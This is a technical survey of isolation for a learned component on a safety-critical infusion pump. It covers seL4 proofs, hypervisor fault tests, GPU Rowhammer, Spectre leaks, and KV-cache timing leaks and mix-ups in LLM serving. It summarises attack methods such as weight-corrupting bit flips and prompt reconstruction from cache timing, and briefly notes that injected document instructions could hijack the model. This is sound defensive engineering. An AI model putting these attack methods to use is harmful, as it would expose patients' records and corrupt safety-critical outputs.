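Rushby proposed the separation kernel in 1981. It makes programs on one computer behave as if they ran on separate machines, connected only by the lines the designer intended. The kernel can be small because the programs themselves decide which messages are safe. Rushby also proposed a method for proving that a kernel achieves this separation, but did not verify a finished kernel. Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference, published the following year, also concerned abstract machines rather than code.

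Strict noninterference forbids even the intended messages between aircraft programs, so Di Vito wanted a definition that would allow them. Di Vito warned that adding exceptions to noninterference for these messages might exempt too much. Di Vito's model instead compares the shared computer with an imaginary system of separate computers, as Rushby's gold standard does. Partitioning holds if every result the applications can produce on the shared computer is one they could also produce on the imaginary system.

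Di Vito wrote this model in PVS, a language and tool for machine-checked proofs, and applied it to a series of simplified designs, including one with shared resources and one with communication between partitions. The proofs are about these designs, not the code of an aircraft kernel. They cover only the separation of memory and similar resources and leave out timing.

### The seL4 proofs

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only what has to run in privileged mode. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs. It has roughly 10,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. A program on seL4 can use a page of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a capability, a token that the kernel keeps and that specifies what the program may do with the object.

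The first proof, finished in 2009, established functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. According to Heiser, the proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. Some configurations also have a proof that the compiler translated the C code correctly.

Functional correctness does not guarantee separation, because a kernel could correctly implement a specification that lets programs interfere with each other. The seL4 team therefore proved further properties of the specification. One is integrity, which means that a running program can change only what its capabilities authorise. A related proof shows that, in a suitable configuration, programs cannot gain more authority than the designer gave them. Together, these results imply that the language model cannot alter the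 limiter's memory if the designer gave it no right to.

A proof of confidentiality, stated as a version of nonleakage, followed in 2013. The designer draws a diagram with an arrow from one partition to another wherever information may flow. The proof shows that a partition's contents can depend only on the scheduler and on partitions that have a path of arrows to it. The proof took about 51 person-months, and along the way the team found channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a program that gave up its own capability could learn whether another partition still held one. The team closed this channel by requiring a configuration in which the last capability never disappears.

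The team proved these properties for the specification because it is much simpler than the C code, and then used functional correctness to extend them to the code. This works only if the specification leaves the kernel no choice that a program could observe. If the specification allowed the kernel to return either 0 or 1, for instance, the C code could return a value that depends on another program's secret and still satisfy the specification. Removing such choices took almost half of the 51 person-months.

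The proofs also depend on conditions that they do not establish. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

- the hardware works as the formal model predicts;
- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, and the code that manages caches, are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in a correct initial state;
- devices that access memory directly are absent or do not misbehave.

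The confidentiality proof covers storage that the kernel controls but not leaks through timing. It also requires the kernel to disable all interrupts except the timer's, so drivers have to check their devices repeatedly instead of waiting for a signal. And the designer has to configure the system correctly. For example, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity holds only if isolated components have no write access to each other.

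### What the seL4 proofs cover now

The proofs apply to particular combinations of processor and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two 2026 results from its *seL4 News*: proofs of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm and of functional correctness for the mixed-criticality version, which adds processor-time budgets.

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
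|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (one board) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm, with hypervisor support | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality version | Yes | Not yet | Not yet |

All of these proofs are for a single processor core. None of the verified configurations accounts for the IOMMU. The version with budgets, which would suit the pump best, still lacks the separation proofs, although the older version can give partitions fixed time slots.

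The record so far supports the proofs. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed two defects that affected verified configurations. One could crash the whole system when a program with certain memory rights performed a cache operation. The other could let one virtual machine's activity overwrite another's register value, which is a small failure of separation. The proofs were still valid because both defects were in code that they assumed to be correct. The next release fixed more problems outside the proofs, including a number that the AI company Anthropic had reported. A developer who relies on seL4 should therefore test each assumption the proofs make.

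### Hypervisors assessed by testing

Most hypervisors have no such proof. Developers assess them with manual tests, fuzzing (feeding a program many unusual inputs) or fault injection (deliberately causing errors). Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone found in *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022) that no single existing tool covers all the mechanisms that isolate partitions, and that evaluators lack precise guidance on what to test. Standards require formal methods only at high levels of assurance, so commercial kernels can meet safety standards without a proof like seL4's, though Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in several of these kernels.

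Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta (2022), in *Certify the Uncertified*, tested whether Jailhouse might be suitable for cars. They ran Linux in one partition of a small two-core computer and FreeRTOS, an operating system for time-critical tasks, in the other. In one-minute runs, they flipped random bits in processor registers while Jailhouse was handling requests and errors. They changed one register every 100 calls to the chosen function in the milder tests, and several every 50 calls in the harsher ones.

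With the milder faults applied to the FreeRTOS partition, it worked correctly in most runs, but the whole system crashed in about 30 per cent. In a few others, only the FreeRTOS partition stopped, which is how a partitioned system should fail. The harsher faults sometimes left that partition completely inactive while Jailhouse still reported it as running. In a car, this could be worse than a visible crash, because a supervisor that relied on the report would not start a back-up.

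The researchers flipped bits far more often than stray particles do, so the 30 per cent figure does not estimate how often Jailhouse would fail on the road. The faults also struck Jailhouse's own privileged code, so the experiment did not test whether a faulty program in one partition could break into another. The seL4 proofs cover that case, but they assume that no bits flip. A developer who used seL4 would still need tests like this one, or hardware that detects such errors.

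### A learned component inside the partition

The seL4 proofs do not depend on what a partition contains. They cover a program that reads and writes its own memory in any way and makes any system call in any order. They therefore cover a neural network with billions of weights as easily as a calculator, and the developer can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof. The separation also holds if hidden instructions in a document take control of the model.

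This applies most clearly to a small model that runs on an ordinary processor core. A larger one would need an accelerator, which usually accesses memory directly. If the accelerator's driver ran in the model's partition, a fault there could make the accelerator overwrite the limiter's data. According to the seL4 Foundation, developers have to verify the drivers of such devices for the proof to carry over. They could instead restrict the accelerator with an IOMMU, but this protection would rest on testing and review. The 64-bit Arm configuration, for example, uses Nvidia's Jetson TX2 board, which has a graphics processor for running neural networks, but the proof covers only the kernel on the main processor.

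The proofs also don't restrict what the model sends through a permitted channel. Once the designer allows the model to send data to the limiter, the limiter's contents may depend on the model in any way that the channel allows, so the model can pass on the wrong weight without violating integrity or confidentiality.

If one arrow lets the patient's notes influence the model and another lets the model influence the limiter, the notes can influence the limiter through the model, even without an arrow between them. Designers of secure systems often use such a chain deliberately, with a trusted program in the middle that blocks improper messages. That program can be a few lines of conventional code, which developers can verify. If a language model took its place, the kernel would still force every message through the model, but there would be no proof of what the model lets through.

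The kernel also provides protection only between partitions. Di Vito assumes that the computer does not protect tasks within a partition from one another. The developer's instructions and the patient's notes share a context window inside a single partition, so the kernel cannot separate them. The same is true of different patients' data if a hospital server handles many pumps with one copy of the model. Giving each patient a partition and a separate copy would let the kernel keep their data apart, but 20 copies of a 16-gigabyte model would need 320 gigabytes of memory.

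## Measurements of interference on shared processors and memory

The proofs about seL4 don't cover timing, and they assume that the hardware works correctly. Even with these proofs, the language model on the infusion pump's computer could slow the dose limiter without touching its memory, and a chip flaw could let one program read or change data that the kernel had assigned to another. Researchers study both problems by running programs side by side and measuring the effects.

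### Delays on a shared bus

A hypervisor controls which memory a program can use, but usually not how fast that memory responds. Processor cores often share a last-level cache, which holds recently used data so that programs don't have to wait for main memory. When the language model reads gigabytes of weights, the weights displace the limiter's data from this cache. The limiter then has to fetch its data from main memory over a bus that the model also uses, and the memory controller queues its requests with the model's. Accelerators lengthen the wait because they transfer data in long bursts.

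*AXI-REALM* (Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) measured these delays on Carfield, an open-source research chip with two general-purpose cores and two accelerators. In a test designed to maximise interference, a core copied 1 kilobyte of data while an accelerator used the same memory in bursts of 256 words. The bus served the two in turn but counted a whole burst as one turn. Each access by the core took 266 clock cycles, and the core ran at 1 per cent of its speed when running alone.

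AXI-REALM is a circuit that sits between the bus and each core or accelerator and splits long bursts into shorter ones. With one-word bursts, an access took 11 cycles, 255 fewer than before, because it waited for one word instead of 256. The core ran at 68 per cent of the speed it reached when running alone. The circuit can also cap how much data each core or accelerator transfers in a given period. Caps that favoured the core raised its speed to 95 per cent but slowed the accelerator's transfers. The circuit adds less than 2 per cent to the chip's area.

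Whether a delay of 266 cycles is dangerous depends on the deadline. Suppose the limiter makes 10,000 memory accesses, one after another, on a processor running at a billion cycles per second. They take 0.11 milliseconds at 11 cycles each and 2.66 milliseconds at 266. If the limiter has 20 milliseconds, it finishes in time either way. In the aviation terms that Rushby quotes, it is safely protected from the accelerator but not strictly protected. If it had only 1 millisecond, the slower accesses would make it miss the deadline, so it would not be safely protected either.

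The circuit helped much less when the core and the accelerator shared a cache. In the hardest case, the core ran at 4 per cent of its standalone speed without the circuit and at 23 per cent with it. Shorter bursts reduce the wait for memory, but they don't stop the accelerator's data from displacing the core's in the cache. To address this, Benz and colleagues suggest further measures, such as reserving part of the cache for each program.

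The tests also included two realistic control programs, which ran while the accelerators ran neural networks. An elevator controller did not slow down, because it spends most of its time calculating and rarely needs the shared memory. A car-window controller slowed by a factor of up to 9.7, and the circuit restored it to 99 per cent of its speed when running alone. The effects differed this much on the same chip, so a timing result for one program is a poor guide to another.

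### A robot arm with and without partitions

Robot arms have much shorter deadlines than infusion pumps, since their controllers often send new commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. In *Jiao*, Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded how regularly a chip with four Arm Cortex-A55 cores sent these commands. They made two 10-minute recordings. In the first, the control software shared the system with other robot software, such as programs that interpret sensor data. In the second, they replayed the same workload under Jailhouse, the hypervisor that Cinque and colleagues had tested by flipping bits. Jailhouse gave the control software its own cores, memory and devices.

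| Deviation from the normal interval | Without partitions | With partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| 99th percentile | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Largest | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Share above 50 µs | 2.04% | 0% |

Partitioning made the timing far more regular, but the controller did not miss a cycle in either recording. An arm that could tolerate an error of a third of a millisecond would have worked without partitions. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the original irregularity came from the cache, the bus or the scheduling of the cores.

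The 10-minute test recorded no deviations above 50 microseconds, but they could still happen. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, the test rules out only rates above about 18 an hour, at 95 per cent confidence. A longer run without one would lower that limit, but only for the workload tested, because a different neighbour could use more of the memory bus.

A single counterexample, such as the burst test on Carfield, is enough to refute a claim that memory protection alone keeps the timing of programs separate on that chip. To set a limit on interference that holds for every workload, the developer also needs an argument from the hardware's design, for example that the bus serves all requesters in strict turn and that no burst exceeds one word. Measurements can then check whether the chip behaves as the argument assumes.

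### Dividing a graphics processor

The pump's accelerator would probably be a graphics processing unit (GPU), which runs a neural network on many compute units at once. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared three methods that Nvidia offers for sharing a GPU between programs. They were interested because TR 5469 suggests having several neural networks vote on an answer, which is cheaper if they can all run on one GPU.

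| Method | Compute units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Shared | Shared |
| Green Contexts | Divided | Shared |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Divided | Divided |

MPS lets programs run at the same time with less switching between them, but it reserves no resources for any of them. Green Contexts reserve compute units for each program in software. MIG divides both compute units and memory in hardware, but only some GPUs support it, and a running program cannot use another partition's resources.

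Martín and colleagues found the highest rate at which each of six image-recognition models could run alone without missing a deadline. They then held one process at this rate while a second process, running the same model, gradually sped up. On the A100, a data-centre GPU, a mid-sized model missed almost no deadlines under MIG. The largest models missed some when the second process ran at high rates, so the researchers concluded that MIG does not isolate programs completely. They did not trace the cause, but MIG partitions still share the card's power supply and its connection to the main computer.

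This was a demanding test because the deadlines left no slack. A developer could choose a longer deadline but couldn't tell from these results how much longer it would have to be. Partitioning can also slow a model down. With three of the A100's seven compute slices, the top rate of one mid-sized model fell from 95 to 76 images a second, while one of the largest stayed at 52.

Models running on small boards for robots and vehicles also share electrical power. On the Jetson Orin Nano, which does not support MIG, Green Contexts gave little protection. With two models running, the board approached its limit of about 20 watts and at times cut the GPU's clock speed almost in half, which slowed both models. The researchers repeated the test on the Jetson Orin AGX, which can draw 50 watts, with the same number of compute units per model and the same top clock speed, and the missed deadlines almost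 disappeared. An analysis of the pump that covered memory, caches and processor time but not electrical power would have missed this source of interference.

### Memory faults that damage a neighbour's model

Partitioning depends on memory keeping whatever a program stores in it. Rowhammer is a physical weakness of memory chips in which accessing one row of memory cells very frequently can disturb the charge in adjacent rows and flip bits there. A program can cause these flips without permission to use the adjacent rows, so correct page tables don't prevent them.

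*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this on the RTX A6000, an Nvidia workstation card with GDDR6 memory. An attacking program and an image-recognition model took turns on the same card. The program flipped one bit in one of the model's weights, which reduced the model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to under 0.1 per cent. Four other models suffered similar damage. These were the worst results of 50 attempts on each model. The weights were 16-bit numbers, and the most damaging flip multiplied a weight by 65,536, so that 0.01 became about 655. Flips in less significant bits made almost no difference.

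The fix was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to let the card repair small errors. ECC used about 6.5 per cent of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues also judged that MIG would block this attack, because it keeps different users' data in separate parts of the memory. They found no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

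In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported three further attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that did more than corrupt data. An unprivileged program could use flipped bits in GPU memory to gain greater access, and in some cases to take control of the whole computer. ECC still stopped all three attacks.

Four months later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that ECC was no longer enough. Their attack produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as the 2025 attack. ECC on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two, but with three it may change the wrong bit and leave the error undetected. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour, and each put the card out of use until a reset. The researchers also took control of the host computer with ECC still on. One version of this attack worked even with the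 IOMMU enabled, but it relied on the only suitable undetected error they found on that card. The other version needed the IOMMU to be off.

The attack worked on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. It produced no bit flips on the tested cards that used high-bandwidth memory, GDDR6X, or GDDR6 in newer generations. These results are only partly reassuring, because experiments in 2025 also supported ECC as a defence against the flips that researchers could then produce, and many of the same researchers defeated it with a stronger attack the following year.

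According to OSG (2026), a consortium that supports shared computing for research, Nvidia now recommends that administrators turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share a GPU. Nvidia also advises using data-centre products where more assurance is needed. Updating the driver is not enough, because the fault is in the hardware. Stronger error correction could help, but it would use more memory and bandwidth.

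For a learned component, the risk depends on who can run programs on the GPU. These attacks need specially written code, and none of the experiments suggests that a neural network causes bit flips in normal use. A pump that runs only the manufacturer's model is therefore much less exposed than a hospital server that also runs code from other people or an agent.

### Leaks through speculative execution

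Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and starting on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work can leave traces in the cache. A second program may be able to infer secret data from those traces by measuring how long memory takes to respond. The best-known attacks of this kind are the Spectre family, which researchers disclosed in 2018.

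In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich used an attack called VMScape to show that a virtual machine could read its host computer's data. Their abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering, describes a leak of 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. The data came from QEMU, a program that emulates devices for virtual machines, and included disk encryption keys. Although the rate is low, an attacker who had found a 32-byte key could read it in a second. The rate is also more than 25 times the limit that security engineers usually set for timing channels.

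The researchers found weaknesses on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake. The Linux kernel documentation lists more Intel families, including Alder Lake and newer, and processors from the Chinese maker Hygon. Linux now clears the processor's stored predictions after a potentially malicious virtual machine has run and before ordinary programs on the host resume. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1 per cent, and TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* reports that the researchers considered the slowdown negligible. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing protections can address the problem on Intel processors.

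Fixes of this kind have not lasted. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reported in August an attack that let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory on Intel and AMD processors with about 92 per cent accuracy, despite all the current defences against this type of Spectre. Both companies confirmed the behaviour. The attack crossed the boundary between a program and the kernel, not the one between virtual machines. It still matters for medical devices, because Team-NB's guide treats separate operating-system processes as usually adequate segregation, and those processes depend on the boundary between program and kernel.

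Some hardware flaws let an attacker change data as well as read it. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes one in AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors that can give an attacker control of a virtual machine under certain conditions. AMD has released updates. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reported two attacks, Mior and Skyfall, on AMD's protected virtual machines. Both work only if the attacker already controls the hypervisor, so they matter more to a hospital that doesn't trust its cloud provider than to one worried about a neighbouring program.

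A leak from the limiter's memory would not change the maximum dose it enforces. But on a server that handles many patients, a leak could expose medical records or a password that lets someone change the pump's settings.

### Aviation guidance and separate processors

Aviation regulators allow critical programs to share a multicore processor but require evidence about interference. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its guidance, AMC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors*, in 2022, and the US Federal Aviation Administration followed with AC 20-193 in 2024. Developers must identify the interference channels (the chip features through which one program could affect another) and verify the measures that control them. If developers can show robust partitioning in both space and time, they may test programs separately. Otherwise, they must show that each program finishes in time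 while all the software runs together in its final configuration.

A developer can replace a neural network without repeating seL4's proofs, but a larger network may use more memory bandwidth and slow other components that share the memory. Even if the network stays the same, a timing test with short patient notes doesn't cover long ones, which need more memory. The developer would have to test the longest permitted notes or limit the network's memory traffic in hardware.

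The guidance does not require separate processors. However, processors that share no memory or cache and communicate only over ordinary data links are outside its scope, so a developer who uses them avoids the interference analysis. The medical standard also gives separate processors as its example of segregation.

Separate processors are easiest to justify when the critical program is small. The pump's dose limiter could run on a cheap microcontroller, so it would no longer share a cache, bus or GPU with other software. Robot makers have long used this approach, controlling motors with microcontrollers and running perception on a separate Linux computer. Yen and colleagues argue that it becomes impractical as robots gain more sensors and accelerators, because each extra computer adds cost, wiring and another part that can fail. Their design puts everything on one chip but reserves a partition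 for a small safety program, which can cut power to the motors and apply the brakes without going through the main controller.

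## Measurements of leaks and mix-ups in shared model caches

The pump's language model, unlike its dose limiter, is too large to have its own processor. A hospital with many pumps would probably run the model for all of them on one server, where requests often share a KV cache as well as hardware, even when they come from different customers. Researchers have found through measurements that response times can reveal what another customer sent, and that a request can receive results computed by a differently configured model.

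### How a KV cache works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information they take from it. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token it generates.

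A token's keys and values depend only on the model's weights, the token itself and the tokens before it. If two requests use the same weights and begin with the same 500 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical, however the requests continue. The server can therefore process a shared opening once, cache its keys and values, and reuse them. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, found that reusing a shared opening of 2,119 tokens on an A100 GPU cut the time to the first token of the answer from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds.

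To find matching entries, the software divides the text into blocks, which contain 16 tokens each by default in vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. It labels each block using a hash function, H, which turns any input into a short code and almost never gives two inputs the same one:

*h*₁ = H(block 1)

*h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*) for every later block

Each label includes the one before it, so it identifies all the text up to that point.

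Suppose two hospitals, North and South, use the same server and send prompts that open with the same 32 tokens of instructions, followed by a patient's notes. Blocks 1 and 2 are identical, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ are too, and South's request reuses North's entries for those blocks. The notes begin in block 3 and differ, so *h*₃ and all later labels differ, even if the same sentence appears further on in both. The formula has no term for the hospital, so if South sent the same notes as North, every label would match, and South could tell from the fast response that someone had already sent them. The formula also leaves out the model's weights, although the entries depend on them.

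### Leaks through response times

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one customer could use a shared cache to reconstruct another's prompt on vLLM and SGLang, a similar program. Their attack, PromptPeek, had an average success rate of 99 per cent for the user's own input and 95 per cent for whole prompts, according to a comparison in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attack needed 148 to 306 requests per token.

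Such rates depend on what the attacker wants to learn. Addagada calculates that reconstructing a block of 16 tokens with no knowledge of its contents would require searching about 10⁸³ possibilities. Confirming a guess takes one request, whatever the block size. If a prompt follows a standard form and only an eight-digit account number varies, there are just 100 million possibilities. Large blocks therefore protect free text much better than forms, which are common in hospitals.

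In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They compared response times for prompts that repeated the opening of an earlier prompt with times for random new ones. They reported caching only if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At least five made changes after the researchers notified them.

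Most large providers now separate their customers' caches. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organization and Anthropic by workspace, a subdivision of an organization. vLLM does not separate users' caches by default.

Customers who buy access through a relay, a company that passes requests on to several providers, may share a cache with each other. Relays often forward everyone's requests under their own account, so the provider sees a single customer. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 model listings on OpenRouter, a large relay. For 12 of them, which carried about a third of the traffic, one account could detect text that another had sent. Providers report how many tokens came from the cache, so the researchers didn't have to measure response times. The paper also examined five open-source gateways, which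 do the same job as a relay, and none separated customers by default. An earlier audit, *CacheProbe* (2026), found that the leak disappeared when customers supplied their own provider accounts.

How much a leak matters depends on what people put in their prompts. Pennas and colleagues ran an automated detector on four public datasets and found personal information in 19 to 27 per cent of prompts in three collections of conversations, and in 76 per cent of a set of training instructions. They then hid these details and had a small language model guess them. In the largest collection, 24.3 per cent of prompts contained personal details and the model recovered them in 22.8 per cent of those, or about 5.5 per cent of all prompts. This is a rough estimate of exposure, because the detector also counts the names of public figures and nobody extracted these prompts from a live service.

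Other traffic can hide the timing difference. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the difference on a live vLLM server with real users. The effect size (the average time difference divided by its variability) fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two programs began sending extra requests. The cached prompt was faster in 79 per cent of pairs before the extra requests began and 63 per cent after, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Abu Bakar does not treat traffic as a defence, and later work supports this caution.

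In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that time saved on one request also speeds up the requests waiting behind it, which gives an attacker more to measure. They replayed real traffic on one server at up to half its capacity and tested whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. A single test had an advantage of at least 0.98, where 1 means the attacker always knows and 0 means the attacker can only guess. With several servers, other GPUs or a larger model, the text had to be at least 4,096 tokens long, and the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 1.

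### Isolation lost in a shared store

Large services run many copies of a model, called workers, each with its own cache. Some services also add a shared store so that workers can reuse one another's entries. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines how the workers' caches and the shared store interact.

A worker can distinguish requests by more than their text, for example by adapter or salt. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model for a task. A salt is a value included in a customer's labels to keep its entries separate from other customers' entries. vLLM introduced salts to prevent timing leaks.

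The shared store has its own labels. Song and colleagues read the code of three programs that connect vLLM to such stores and found that all three based the labels on the tokens and, at most, the model's name and a few technical settings. None of the programs received the salt, the adapter or the version of the weights, so the store treated requests as equivalent even when the worker had deliberately kept them apart. An engineer could check each layer separately and find that it worked as designed.

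The researchers then ran the software with 12 models from seven families. With the store off, a request with a different salt could not use the first customer's entries. With the store on, a request to another worker received those entries in all seven families. In a further test, an observer tried to pick the victim's prompt from a list of candidates using response times alone. The observer was always right with up to ten candidates and right 93 per cent of the time with 100, compared with 1 per cent for guessing.

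The observer needed the right prompt on the list, so this test did not show that an attacker could reconstruct an unknown prompt. The leak disappeared when the researchers saturated the store with traffic. SGLang 0.5.20 kept customers with different salts apart in the shared store, but version 0.5.8 did not. A developer who relies on salts therefore has to test the exact release and test again after each update.

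### Wrong entries that changed answers

These leaks expose information but do not change the victim's answer. The missing details can also change the answer, which matters more for a safety claim because safety standards mainly address harm.

Suppose the hospital uses one adapter for adult wards and another for children's wards. A worker using the adult adapter processes a set of notes and saves the entries. A second worker, using the children's adapter, then receives the same notes. Because the text matches, the store supplies the saved entries, and the second worker bases its answer on what the adult adapter computed. This can happen without an attacker and produces no error message. It wouldn't insert another patient's notes, because the store matches entries only when the text is the same.

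Song and colleagues measured the effect by having one worker fill the store and a second worker with a different configuration use it. For the adapter tests, they trained two adapters to label reviews in opposite ways.

| Difference between workers | Task | Accuracy without the other's entries | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 100 short reviews | 94% | 64% |
| Adapter | 200 film reviews | 94.5% | 71.5% |
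| Model version (0.5 billion parameters) | 300 reviews | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Model version (32 billion parameters) | 300 reviews | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Precision of the weights | 200 reviews | 97% | 97% |
| Number format of the cache | Reasoning questions | 94% | 0% |

In the first row, 32 correct answers became wrong and 2 wrong answers became correct. The difference for the largest model was small enough that it could be due to chance. The last row comes from SGLang because vLLM's main connector already included the number format in its labels. A related mismatch on SGLang left the request waiting for entries that never finished loading. On a pump, this would be a timing failure because the nurse's message would not arrive.

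To test whether the other adapter's cache entries caused the errors, the researchers varied how much of the prompt used them. Accuracy fell from 92 to 76 per cent when the share rose from zero to a quarter, and larger shares made little further difference. A few reused blocks at the start of the prompt, where the instructions usually are, may therefore cause most of the errors.

The opposed adapters were a demanding test, since real adapters would usually give the same answers. When the researchers used a publicly released model and its instruction-trained version, 18 of 20 prompts received the other model's entries, but accuracy was 94 per cent either way. Errors appeared when the two configurations gave different answers and the reused text determined the result. This could still happen if the manufacturer retrained the model to correct a dangerous mistake, because the old and new versions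 would give different answers in exactly the cases the update was meant to fix.

How often mix-ups happen depends on how the service directs requests. In two artificial workloads for workers with different weight precision, between 1.5 and 83.5 per cent of requests received the wrong cache entries. With four workers and 600 requests, the rate was 10 per cent when the service spread requests evenly and almost zero when it kept sending similar requests to the same worker. If accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on affected requests, a 10 per cent rate would add about 3 wrong answers per 100 requests. A safety function that failed on about 3 per cent of demands could not reach SIL 2.

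The risk is highest just after a restart, when a worker's own cache is empty and it looks everything up in the store. In one test, a worker joined during an update, after the old model had filled the store. All 100 of its requests received old entries, and accuracy was 73 per cent. Correcting the labels raised it to 92 per cent. Testing the new model alone would not have revealed the problem. Such a service would fail the Collins test for partitioning, because the same request to the same model can receive a different answer depending on what another worker processed earlier.

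All these tests ran on a single host, and no public traffic records include the configuration that produced each entry. The study therefore shows that the mix-ups can occur and change answers, but not how common they are in commercial services.

### Defences against leaks

The surest defence is not to share entries between customers. A service can give each user a separate cache, or add a salt to the first label:

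*h*₁ = H(salt, block 1)

Since every later label includes the first, the salt separates all of a customer's entries from other customers' entries. Other defences let customers share some entries. CacheSolidarity restricts an entry after a second customer uses it. SafeKV and CachePrune try to detect sensitive text and share the rest.

| Defence | What the protection depends on | Measured or estimated effect |
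|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per user | Structure: no shared entries | First token 2.3–8.9% later on a 13-billion-parameter model, 8.3–38.9% on one with 70 billion (Chu and colleagues) |
| Salt after public text | Structure: no shared private entries | Costs 1.7–2.5% higher than with full sharing (Sun and colleagues) |
| CacheSolidarity | A rule about reuse, with exceptions | Up to 70% more reuse than separate caches (Pennas and colleagues) |
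| SafeKV | Detection of sensitive text | Up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches (Chu and colleagues) |
| CachePrune | Detection of sensitive text | First token up to 4.5 times sooner than with no sharing (its developers) |

These figures come from different models and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Separate caches add little overhead when customers mostly repeat their own text, but much more when they all send the same long document.

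Sun and Xiao conclude that giving each account its own salt prevents all leaks if, among other conditions, the attacker has no access to the victim's account and the victim's answers have a fixed length. The salt also has to reach every layer that stores entries, as the shared stores and relays show. Placing the salt after the public instructions lets customers reuse the cached instructions. An attacker can still learn whether someone recently used those instructions, which is harmless if everyone already knows them.

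Adding random delays is less promising. Sun and Xiao found that reducing their attack's advantage to 0.1 required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, roughly 9 to 16 times the timing difference the delays had to hide. They also proved that if a defence shares text between customers and customers can notice a benefit, that benefit reveals something about what others sent, so sharing that leaks nothing can benefit only the provider.

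Pennas and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for CacheSolidarity, meaning that an attacker sees the same pattern of reused and new blocks whatever other customers' entries contain. The proof does not cover a secret in the first block or a correct guess on the first try. In tests on public datasets, about 4 per cent of prompts remained unprotected. Pennas and colleagues recommend full isolation for anyone who needs absolute security. Sun and Xiao later found that the marks CacheSolidarity puts on reused entries also leak, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares only caches with the same marks.

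Detection is weaker evidence because it depends on recognising every secret. Pennas and colleagues tested their own version of SafeKV, which missed about 3 per cent of prompts with secrets. It had trouble with indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which are common in medical notes. CachePrune also depends on detecting secrets. In *CACHEPRUNE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) could not directly recover any token the detector had marked, but an attacker using the surrounding text guessed 2.2 per cent of these tokens exactly. Direct recovery rose when the researchers made the detector miss more tokens.

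CachePrune could also let one customer's text affect another customer's answers. It reuses passages from the middle of prompts, where the stored entries depend on the text that came before them in the first customer's prompt. To limit this effect, it recomputes about a quarter of each passage's tokens. The quality score still fell from 0.30 to 0.28 on one test and from 0.25 to 0.23 on another, and was unchanged on a third. Wu and colleagues consider this negligible. For a safety claim, however, the developer would have to show that another customer's text could not change an important answer. This problem does not arise when the software reuses only identical openings.

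### Preventing mix-ups

Separate caches for each customer do not prevent mix-ups between two versions of the same customer's model. Song and colleagues therefore propose that labels in a shared store must differ if two configurations would produce different entries for the same text, or if the customers are not allowed to share.

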